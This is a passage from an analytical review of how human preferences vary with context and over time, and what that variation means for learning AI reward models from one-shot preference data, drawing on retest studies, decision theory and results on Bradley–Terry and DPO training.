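The two groups with stable answers simplified their decisions as the study went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have tired of the task and considered only what mattered most to them. Or they may have worked out their views by making the choices, as research on preference construction would suggest, and dropped the considerations that turned out not to matter.

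If participants were tired, a developer should give more weight to the early sessions, when they considered all the information. The later sessions are the better guide if participants' views had become clearer.

More choices of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. Suppose someone weighs years of life, children and waiting time in the first session, but only years of life in the fourth. They may be bored, or they may have concluded that nothing else should count. They would pick the same patients in either case, so the same model would fit. Response times don't help much, since they would have reason to answer quickly in both cases. Participants had about two days to recover from each short session, which makes ordinary tiredness less likely, but they could still have become bored with the whole exercise.

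Participants who completed all five sessions also rated how much each characteristic had influenced them. Those with stable answers gave ratings that differed more from the weights fitted to their choices than other participants' ratings did, apparently because they named more characteristics than their choices reflected. This slightly favours fatigue as the explanation, since someone who had decided that only one thing mattered would have little reason to list others. But the difference between groups was barely significant and disappeared when people ranked the characteristics instead of rating them, and people may not know how they decide.

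### Whether a changed answer lasts

A third round of questions can help distinguish a change of mind from wavering. Someone who has changed their mind should give the new answer again. If people instead pick each answer at random, with a fixed leaning toward one of two options, half of those who switch in the second round will switch back in the third, however strong their leanings are.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again 6–8 days later. Among the 288 people in this part of the study, 49% of ratings changed. Depending on the dilemma, 8–20% of participants crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not". More than half of the participants reversed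 at least one judgment, so the reversals were not limited to a few erratic people.

After another 6–8 days, 241 of them answered a third time. The changes had generally not lasted. People who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it between the second and third as people who had not. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change their answers.

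Participants therefore probably made most of these changes without deliberately changing their minds. They may still have had moral values. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider the possibility that people judge such cases consistently in real life and that the survey measured their judgments badly, perhaps because few people take hypothetical trolley dilemmas seriously. Still, the correlation between the first two rounds was 0.66, similar to what other researchers have found for questionnaires about general moral principles, so the dilemmas do not seem unusually unreliable.

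### Answers from people with no opinion

A more radical explanation for changing answers comes from political science. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions up to four years apart. Many people changed sides, but the changes in each direction almost cancelled out. Answers given four years apart matched about as well as answers given two years apart. If opinions had been drifting, the match should have been worse over the longer gap.

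Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. In the most extreme version of the theory, everyone either has a fixed opinion or guesses each time they are asked. A guesser choosing between two options changes sides half the time, so if 20% of respondents change sides, 40% must be guessing. The other half of the guessers repeat their answer by chance and look the same as people with fixed opinions.

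A milder account also fits the same 20%. If everybody leaned towards one side and chose it about 89% of the time, 20% would still change sides between two interviews. The political scientist John Zaller proposed something closer to this, as Ghafouri and colleagues recount. He argued that people hold many considerations that pull in different directions, and answer according to whichever come to mind. Their answers vary, but the average of many answers reveals something real about them, unlike the average of a guesser's answers. Two interviews cannot show which account is right, although the difference matters a good deal to anyone who wants to use the answers.

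### Ratings of AI responses

Ghafouri and colleagues sort the ratings that developers use to train language models into four types:

- A non-attitude carries no information about what the person values, so developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference, formed while answering, carries some information, but developers should interpret it with caution and improve how they ask.
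- A measurement artefact comes from a failure of the task, such as a confusing scale or a response that the rater didn't read. Developers should fix the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference reflects the person's real values or tastes, even if these are not fully formed, and is suitable for training.

The researchers looked for each type in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and in 136 of these the scores differed by at least 15 points. In about half of the 136, the chatbot's responses were different, which could fully justify the different scores. Only 44 cases involved the same person, prompt, response and AI model.

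In one of these cases, a participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified this as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain it. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, since the answer could seem balanced or evasive. When a participant gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt, the researchers judged the difference a measurement artefact.

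Of the 44 cases, the researchers classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% does not apply to all ratings in PRISM or any other dataset. The labels also depend on the researchers' own reading of each case. They report that every inconsistent rating of a greeting or similar pleasantry was a non-attitude, but this follows largely from their criteria, which treat such content as offering nothing to have a preference about. The person who gave "Hello" three different scores might just as well have moved the slider carelessly.

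The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme with how widely random selections of that person's ratings varied. They did not use repeated answers to the same question. They then drew many panels of five raters and took the majority verdict on each prompt. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the less variable half of raters, and for 11 when they came only from the more variable half.

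On this measure, a person who finds one privacy question harmless and another alarming counts as inconsistent, even if they would give the same ratings every day. The less variable raters were also stricter, scoring prompts about 13 points higher on average, so the verdict on some prompts depends on which raters a developer keeps. The experiment gives little reason to think that the discarded half had no real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this filtering produces a better reward model.

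### A retest with people's own questions

In the main study of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had put to ChatGPT. One response in each pair used stored information about the participant and the other did not. In a small repeat experiment from October 2026, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

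Participants should have been more consistent here than in most annotation work, because the questions were their own and the researchers had picked pairs of responses that differed substantially. Those who had originally called one response "much better" preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for those who had called it "slightly better". Some of the others may have moved to "about the same" rather than preferring the other response. With so few comparisons, the overall rate of 68.0% has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points either way, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

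The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences. This makes the test more reliable, but it excludes the close comparisons, where developers most need to know whether the model works.

People may judge the similarity of AI responses more consistently than they judge which response they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay. They gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Matching a score exactly is harder than preferring the same response twice, so these results compare well with the 68.0%, although the samples are too small for a firm comparison. If the difference is real, some of the instability in preferences comes from deciding what one likes,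 not only from the difficulty of reading two long texts.

### Inattention, noise models and averaging

Inattention is the simplest explanation for these inconsistencies, and it surely accounts for some of them, including the high scores for responses that only repeated the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with the content. The kidney studies are better evidence that inattention doesn't explain every case, because participants passed attention checks, answered easy pairs almost perfectly, and slowed down when they departed from their usual choice.

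A defender of current methods could also say that reward models already allow for noise. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people waver most when two options are nearly equal in value, as Boerstler and colleagues found. If a person picks one patient over another 86% of the time, the formula gives a reward gap of about 1.8 between the two. On this account, noise explains much of the instability in the kidney studies without any change of preference or new theory. Developers could also estimate a separate level of noise for each rater and each question.

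Ghafouri and colleagues accept that noise models are available, but object that a single noise term treats guesses and constructed preferences alike when they need different treatment. The objection is sound in principle, but in practice it helps only if developers can tell the two apart, which in PRISM took a researcher's judgment about each case. Noise models have a clearer weakness when errors consistently lean in one direction, because they usually assume that errors balance out.

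The same weakness means that averaging many raters' scores won't always remove errors. In PluriHarms, people rated two differently worded questions about how to find security flaws in an app. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the questions equivalent, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. The average scores were almost identical, at 48 and 49, because the individual differences cancelled out. For two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, also judged equivalent, 24% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. Adding raters would make these two averages more precise but would not bring them closer together.

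Even errors that cancel out can distort the reward model. Suppose that 60% of raters have a view and prefer A to B by 70 to 30, while the other 40% guess. A then wins 62% of all comparisons, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49. The reward model still ranks A higher, but it understates how one-sided opinion was among the raters who had a view. Averaging over many raters also doesn't help a developer who wants an assistant to follow one person's preferences.

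### The limits of studies lasting days

In Keswani and colleagues' study, participants who finished all five sessions took a little over eight days on average. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong followed people for about two weeks, and the retest of chatbot responses took three days. Over such periods, most people have little reason to change their view of imaginary patients or runaway trolleys. The finding that few changes lasted is therefore weak evidence of how many would occur over a year in which a participant became seriously ill or had a child. Short gaps may also make answers look more stable than they are, because some people remember their earlier answers.

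Longer studies suggest that lasting change does occur. *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide* followed students' moral decision-making through four years of college. The correlation between the first and last years was 0.52 for their sense of moral obligation and 0.53 for their decisions. The researchers used a method designed to remove measurement error, so unreliable answers are unlikely to fully explain why these correlations fall below 1. Many students had probably changed relative to their classmates.

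Two measurements four years apart cannot show whether a student kept a new position. Kiley (2021) used repeated interviews from the US General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014 to compare two accounts of attitude change, one in which people temporarily depart from a settled baseline and one in which they adopt a new position and keep it. Telling them apart requires at least one more interview, long enough after the change for a passing mood or a partial memory of an earlier answer to have faded.

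## Ways preferences change over time

Lasting changes in preference can have very different causes. Someone may switch permanently from beef to lentils because they read about heart disease, thought harder about animals, found beef too expensive, or slowly developed different tastes. A record of their meals would look the same in each case, but the cases differ in whether the person had a stable goal that an AI system could aim to serve. The person who read about heart disease wanted to stay healthy all along, but it is harder to find a similar goal behind a slow shift in taste.

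Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition (deliberately changing oneself) as ways in which preferences change, and also discuss transformation.

### Learning facts and discovering tastes

The simplest preference changes come from learning about the world. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may drop the preference, even though she still wants healthy teeth as much as before.

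Decision theorists write the value of an option X as an average over the ways the world might turn out:

U(X) = Σ P(w | X) · u(w)

Here P(w | X) is the probability of outcome w if she chooses X, and u(w) is how much she wants that outcome. Suppose she assigns a utility of 10 to avoiding cavities this year and −1 to the taste of fluoride, and she thinks fluoride raises her chance of avoiding cavities from 60% to 80%. Fluoride toothpaste then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, and plain toothpaste has 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she learns that fluoride makes no difference to cavities, its expected utility falls to 5 and she switches to plain toothpaste. Only the probabilities have changed, so an AI system could treat u as a fixed target and help her get the facts right.

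News can also change u itself. A sociable person who learns that a close friend has died may lose all interest in parties, even though they haven't found out that parties are worse at providing something they want.

People can also lack information about themselves. Someone who has never eaten an oyster may prefer steak, then try one and love it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that developers could treat such cases like learning, by assuming the person has true preferences they haven't yet discovered.

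It is hard to tell whether an experience revealed a taste or created one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes two experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI system became more likely to choose an AI over a human for future conversations of this kind. They may have discovered that talking to an AI suited them, or the conversation may have given them a new taste. The participants chose immediately afterwards, so the experiments also don't show whether the shift would last.

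The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists never need to assume that tastes change. On their account, someone who comes to love Mozart always wanted the pleasure that music gives, and listening has made them better at getting it. A heroin user always wanted euphoria, which takes more heroin to produce as the habit grows. If they were right, people's underlying goals would stay fixed while their behaviour changed. But a modeller with enough freedom to pick the hidden goal can fit almost any behaviour, which is also the problem with redescribing outcomes to make Maurice's choices consistent. The account also fits poorly with self-restraint, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites as evidence of real preference change, since people who plan around their future appetites assume that those appetites can change. A goal as abstract as "euphoria" would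 also give a developer little guidance.

### Reflection

A person's preferences can change even if they learn no new facts. Someone who enjoys meat and believes that cruelty to animals is wrong may one day connect the two and start to prefer vegetarian meals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI system could model people as reasoners with limited time and attention, and infer what they would want if they thought longer.

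This gives a fixed target only if every line of further thought would lead to the same conclusion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that a person's starting principles may conflict with none overriding the others, so that more than one conclusion is defensible. The meat eater may also care about cooking their grandmother's recipes, and might settle on either diet after careful thought. Reflection would then rule out some preferences, such as those that rest on a plain contradiction, but would still leave more than one.

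### Adaptation and drift

Some people come to want only what they can get. Philosophers call such preferences *adaptive*, and the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew attention to them. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala. Women there did heavy work for less pay than men and had no prospect of promotion, but Jayamma did not protest, because she thought this was how things were.

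A preference has adapted to limited options only when the person stops wanting what is unavailable. A worker who takes a badly paid job because there is no other may still want better pay, so taking the job does not show that the worker's preference has adapted.

Someone who has never had a chance of promotion may never have formed a wish for equal pay, so we can't assume that Jayamma had the wish and suppressed it. A suppressed wish should resurface once equal pay becomes possible. But if she never formed the wish, the preferences she would have had under fairer conditions belong to a life she did not lead, and it isn't obvious which of the many possible fairer lives to choose. Whether an AI system should respect adaptive preferences is a separate, moral question.

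Drift is gradual change in preferences that nobody chooses and that no new reason supports. (Machine learning researchers use "preference drift" more broadly, for any change over time in the preferences that generate training data.) Someone may love loud bars at 20 and quiet dinners at 45 without having learned anything bad about bars. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that adolescents are especially drawn to novelty and the approval of their peers, while older people care more about their emotional lives and close relationships. These patterns may help a developer predict how a person's preferences will change, but accurately predicting what someone will want at 45 doesn't make it right to give it to them at 20.

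Choosing between options can change a person's preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A person comparing two chatbot answers of about equal quality might therefore come to like the style they picked slightly more, and their original preference may have been too weak to serve as an alignment target.

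### Aspiration and transformative experience

People sometimes set out to change what they want. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses students who take a music appreciation class though classical music does not yet move them. Such a student can't fully explain why the effort is worthwhile, because they are still learning to hear what is valuable in the music. Callard calls the student's reasons *proleptic*, meaning they rest on a value the student only partly grasps and expects to understand better later.

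Unlike someone whose tastes drift, the student has a goal, but their idea of what it means to love music will change as they learn more about it. An AI system that maximised their present enjoyment would replace the symphonies with songs they already like. If it instead tried to satisfy the preferences of the music lover they hope to become, it would have to guess at preferences that do not exist yet.

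In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers preference changes that are harder to foresee. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it and also changes what they care about most. The main example is having a first child. Someone who treasures travel and free time may prefer to stay childless, but after having a child, the same person may prefer being a parent to any life without that child.

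More information will not resolve this conflict, because part of what the person needs to know comes only with the experience, and parents who say they are glad they had children are judging by preferences that parenthood helped to form. Paul concludes that people can still make such a choice rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the new life and their new preferences would be like. This may help the person decide, but it does not give an AI system a preference ranking that holds both before and after the birth.

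The person may have wanted a meaningful life throughout, but the would-be traveller and the parent disagree about what makes a life meaningful, so the shared goal doesn't settle what to do. Callard raises a stronger objection, that becoming a parent rarely happens all at once. People often spend years imagining family life, looking after other people's children and learning what parents value. To the extent that they do, they can at least partly foresee their later preferences, and the change is more like the music student's.

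### Reversals caused by the approach of a reward

People can also reverse a preference because time has passed, even though they still value things the same way. This *time inconsistency* can occur when someone ranks two rewards that arrive on different dates, then reverses the ranking as the dates get closer.

A common model of this is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward of size A that arrives in D days has the present value

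V = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. Suppose that k is 0.1 and someone can have either $100 on a certain date or $150 ten days after it.

| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $150 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 75 |

A month before the first payment, the person prefers to wait for the $150. Ten days before it they are indifferent, and on the day itself they take the $100. The formula and the value of k are the same throughout.

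The reversal would not happen if the person discounted at a constant rate, such as 3% a day. Ten extra days would then multiply a reward's value by 0.97^10, or about 0.74, however far off the two dates were. The $150 would always be worth about 1.1 times as much as the $100. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) proved a general version of this result. When the weight people give to a future pleasure depends on how far away it is, they will in general keep to their original plans only if they discount at a constant rate.

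Strotz assumed that people's future desires and means turn out exactly as they expected, which rules out surprise as the reason they break their plans. People who know they are inconsistent can protect themselves by removing options in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz himself chose to receive a nine-month academic salary in twelve monthly payments, even though he earned less interest that way. People can also restrict themselves to plans they know they will carry out.

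Kanwal and Tran count such reversals as a form of preference change. They are right in the sense that the person ranks the same two payments differently in June and July. But the developer would have to respond differently if the person's outlook had changed, and a second question can help tell the two cases apart. In June, the developer asks the person to choose between $100 in 30 days and $150 in 40 days. In July, the developer offers the same amounts with the same delays, now counted from July. A person who is only time-inconsistent will choose the $150 both times, whereas someone who has become less patient may choose the $100 in July.

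Strotz made a similar distinction between people who learn to plan consistently although their tastes remain impatient and people whose upbringing has changed their tastes, so that they discount the future differently.

An AI system can use the stable formula behind a reversal to predict the person's choices, but not to decide whether to serve the patient ranking or the impatient one. Strotz thought economists could not settle this by appealing to what the consumer wants, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals".

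### Projection bias

If people could foresee how their preferences would change, a developer could ask about the future in the first session. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people's forecasts go wrong in a consistent way. People usually know the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. In the simplest version of the model, a person now in state s′ predicts how much they will enjoy c in a future state s as

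predicted utility = (1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)

The state might be hunger, addiction or being used to an illness. With α = 0 the forecast is correct, and with α = 1 the person expects to feel exactly as they do now.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Some chose when they were hungry and others just after lunch, and the snack was due either late in the afternoon, when they would probably be hungry, or after lunch. The percentages choosing an unhealthy snack were:

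| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Full now | 56% | 26% |

Hungry workers allowed for the fact that they would be full after lunch, but not enough. Fewer of them chose an unhealthy snack for then than for late afternoon. But if the 26% and 78% reflect what people want when full and when hungry, the hungry workers' choices for after lunch were about 31% of the way from the first figure to the second. The full workers' choices for late afternoon were off by about 42% in the other direction. These figures are only a rough guide to α, because the model concerns how much people enjoy things, not how many people choose them. The workers made these errors even though hunger is a familiar feeling.

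Forecasts about larger changes show the same pattern. People without kidney disease predicted that long-term dialysis would give them a quality of life of 0.39, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). Dialysis patients rated their own at 0.56. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research in which more precise scales widened the gap, which suggests that it isn't just a difference in how patients use the scale. They also cite a study that followed people waiting for a kidney transplant. A year later, those who had received one were less well off than they had predicted, and those who had not were better off.

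Projection bias can also make people abandon their plans, but for a different reason from the one Strotz described. Loewenstein and colleagues give the example of a stressed student who starts smoking, intending to quit after graduation, but becomes addicted. The student's desire for cigarettes has grown more than the student foresaw.

### A 13-week survey of everyday preferences

There is little data on how often everyday preferences change around life events. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected some to make simulated users realistic in a test of AI models. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and gathered 83,024 ratings. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, on topics such as spicy food, crowded places, competition and following social norms. Participants also described a new experience they had planned for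 the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those before the event and again at the next survey.

Of the 470 events that had taken place or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% were followed by large shifts, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Li and colleagues counted an event as followed by large shifts if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, half the scale's range. The share depends heavily on this threshold, rising to 45.7% at two points and falling to 6.6% at four. Participants had also chosen six preferences that they thought the event might affect, so the figure does not measure how often preferences change in general.

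The 17.5% figure also doesn't show that the events caused the shifts. Li and colleagues excluded delayed and cancelled events, and they report no comparable rate for those events or for periods without an event. Some of the shifts must come from the ordinary instability of people's answers. If each of the six ratings had an independent 13% chance of moving by three points for no lasting reason, about as many events would have met the criterion. That would be a lot of noise, so the events probably explain some of the shifts, but estimating how many requires a comparison group. Later surveys asked about the same preferences and could show whether the shifts lasted, but the 17.5% is based on only two ratings of each preference.

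The survey is also a poor guide to the wider population, because all but one of the participants who gave their age group were under 40, and 86.9% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training. It may be more informative about the people who supply preference data to AI developers.

Participants also predicted their own ratings up to twelve weeks ahead. Li and colleagues suggest using these predictions to test for projection bias, which should make predicted ratings change less than actual ones. They do not report how accurate the predictions were. Such a test would have to allow for noise, because a person whose ratings fluctuate around a steady average will also appear to have predicted too little change. Better evidence would be ratings that moved, on average, in the predicted direction but further than predicted.

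## The argument against eliciting preferences once

The case against one-shot elicitation has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People's preferences vary with context and change over time.
2. Some of this variation is not noise.
3. One-shot elicitation covers few contexts and a single time.
4. Different accounts of the variation fit one-shot data equally well but predict different later choices.
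5. The data therefore cannot settle what an AI system should align to.

The evidence that preferences really vary is stronger across contexts than over time. Preference reversals between choices and prices follow a pattern that careless answering cannot produce, whereas most studies that repeat a question cover only days or weeks. In the larger kidney study, Keswani and colleagues fitted decision rules to each person's sessions and found that the rules from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Noise at a constant level would not produce this trend, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

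The argument fails if a person's preferences don't really vary. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) proves that if one fixed preference governs a person's choices, then under certain technical conditions an estimate based on choices between pairs of options converges on that preference as the number of choices grows. One long session would be enough for such a person.

### Three explanations for the same choices

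Suppose that someone compares short and long answers to many questions and picks the short one 70% of the time. They may have a fixed but noisy preference, with a 70% chance of picking the short answer in any setting. Or they may always want short answers at work and never at leisure, and 70% of the questions came from work. Or they may have a noisy preference for short answers that will reverse next month, when they finish a rushed project and have time to read. The explanations predict these rates of choosing the short answer:

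| Explanation | This month, overall | This month, at work | This month, at leisure | Next month, at work | Next month, at leisure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed but noisy | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Depends on setting | 70% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| About to reverse | 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% |

A developer whose dataset does not record the setting sees only that the person chose the short answer 70% of the time. Suppose the person goes part-time, and only 20% of their questions come from work. If their preference is fixed and noisy, they will still choose the short answer 70% of the time. If they prefer short answers only at work, they will choose them 20% of the time, and a system that always gives short answers will be wrong 80% of the time, even though the person's preferences have not changed.

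Recording the setting separates these two explanations, because at leisure the noisy person would still choose the short option 70% of the time, while the person whose preference depends on the setting would never choose it. Asking the same question twice also works, but only if the setting is the same both times. The noisy person would then give matching answers 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and the other person always would. If the setting varied at random between the two occasions, both people would give matching answers 58% of the time.

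This month's choices can't show whether a preference is fixed or about to reverse, so the developer has to ask again next month. The developer also needs to record the setting, because with only the date they could mistake dependence on the setting for a reversal. If the share of questions from work fell to 30% next month, someone who wants short answers only at work would choose them 30% of the time, and so would someone who had changed their mind.

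### Why more of the same data does not help

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved a related result for a pool of annotators who each make an anonymous forced choice between A and B. They describe each question by three quantities:

- μ is the share of people choosing A minus the share choosing B.
- τ is persistent disagreement, meaning the variance between people's individual leanings, each on a scale from −1 (always B) to 1 (always A).
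- α is the share of responses that hide a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare. The model assumes that people in this position toss a fair coin because the form demands an answer.

Forced choices determine μ. But every combination of τ and α (neither below zero) that satisfies

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

produces exactly the same data, however many people answer. If 70% choose A, then μ is 0.4, α can be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ can be anything from 0 to 0.84 − α. Three very different groups of annotators fit:

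| Annotators | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier answer | Would abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 70% chance of picking A | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always pick A and 60% toss a coin | 42% | 30% | 60% |

A developer can find τ by asking the same people twice, because τ is twice the gap between the two disagreement rates. Letting people abstain reveals α. Knowing both, the developer can tell whether to average out the disagreement, personalise the system or ask a better question. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a similar finding by Chidambaram and colleagues for DPO, that choices between two options are sometimes not enough to tell apart groups with different preferences.

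The same algebra applies to one person if we replace people with settings and repeat the question within each setting. But the model assumes that repeated answers are independent, which fails if people remember their first answer. It also assumes that each person's leaning stays the same between the two answers, so a change of mind would be counted as noise. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, and a developer would have to repeat each question many times because the quantities are specific to each question.

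### Hidden context and Borda count

If a developer trains on such data anyway, the reward model still has to give each response a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or what month it is. It proves that with hidden context, the scores from Bradley–Terry training rank responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

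If every pair of options is compared equally often, the best-fitting rewards make each option's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. An option with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate, so the option that wins most often gets the highest reward, even if people prefer it only slightly.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that DPO follows the same rule. One of their examples concerns three equally large groups of users who want summaries of different lengths. The rewards could equally well belong to one person in three equally common settings:

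| Summary | Reward before a meeting | Reward on a phone | Reward at other times | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% |

The Borda counts assume that the person always picks the summary with the higher reward and splits ties evenly. The medium summary wins two-thirds of its comparisons, so it gets the highest score, even though it has the lowest average reward and is never what the person wants when length matters most to them. If the person instead chooses noisily according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary still wins, but only by 50.3% to 49.8%.

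Borda count also depends on which options the developer compares. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group of users gives responses A, B and C rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average, yet raising C's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% moves DPO's top choice from B to A, even with unlimited data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain why the mix of responses matters. When no single reward function can reproduce all the choice rates in the data, Bradley–Terry training finds the closest approximation, giving more weight to the prompts and pairs that appear more often.

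### Whether averages are good enough

A developer who builds one system for everybody might reply that it only has to do well on average, and ordinary training sometimes achieves this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average reward if hidden context shifts the value of each option independently and with the same distribution. Temporary errors of judgment could plausibly meet this condition, but a move from work to leisure does not, because it makes short answers less attractive and long ones more attractive at the same time.

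The learned ranking can go wrong because comparisons do not record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the feedback comes from richer students, who would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Poorer students need this information badly, so including it is better on average, but a chatbot trained on comparisons leaves it out. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons alone.

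Even a correct average holds only for a particular mix of settings. If 70% of questions come from work in one month and 20% in another, the first month's average is wrong for the second.

Developers can sometimes detect that context is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a spread of possible scores for each response. Their dataset combined choices by people judging helpfulness with choices by people judging harmlessness, without recording which was which. In one version of the method, the responses explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when the researchers trained on each half separately. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to elicit harm. The best of the new models did so for 13% when the researchers penalised responses with a wide spread. But developers cannot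 tell from a wide spread alone whether it comes from noise, disagreement or missing context.

### Narrow tasks

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against using preferences as the target for general-purpose assistants, but they accept that a single reward can work for narrow tasks. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or do their maths homework, they usually know how to trade off cost against quality or time against comfort. If the AI system is also limited in what it can do, a poorly learned reward does limited damage. They also think it reasonable to treat preferences as static when an AI system interacts with people only briefly and its wider social setting matters little.

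This is a large concession, because many commercial systems do one job. The developer of a tool that only drafts work emails doesn't need to know what its users want to read on holiday. One session at work covers the relevant context, so the developer only has to worry about change over time. People use a general chatbot in many contexts, which one session can't cover. Its developer could train a separate reward for each context, but the system would then have to detect which context it was in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this approach as adequate for limited systems, but not for an assistant that helps someone across their whole life.

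### Filling the gaps with other people's choices

A developer can reasonably cover more contexts without observing everyone in each one. If people who want short answers at work usually want long ones at leisure, the developer can observe some people in both settings and use the pattern to predict what others want. It can test this method on people it has observed in both settings. The predictions are less accurate for people whose preferences are unusual.

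Traditional recommender systems suggest what similar people chose. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumes people's choices match, on average, the ones they would make after careful thought with all the information available at the time. Retirement saving is a counterexample. In a US survey the paper cites, more than half of people aged 60–79 wished they had saved more, so a system that copied their choices would repeat a common mistake.

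Collecting far more data on the same person's behaviour does not remove this problem. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats. The owner loves Doritos but buys only small bags to avoid eating too many. The pantry correctly predicts that the owner will finish whatever is there, so it orders bigger bags, and the owner eats more than they want to.

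They also discuss an audit of Facebook, where the algorithm ranked posts lower if they came from friends of another ethnic group, even after accounting for users' interest in the content. When asked to consider the posts deliberately, users valued both groups' posts about equally. The researchers did not find the same bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, where users choose more slowly. The algorithm probably learned the bias from users' automatic clicks. A developer who wants to serve users' considered preferences therefore needs a theory of how those preferences produce behaviour in order to infer them from what users do.

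### Asking better questions in one session

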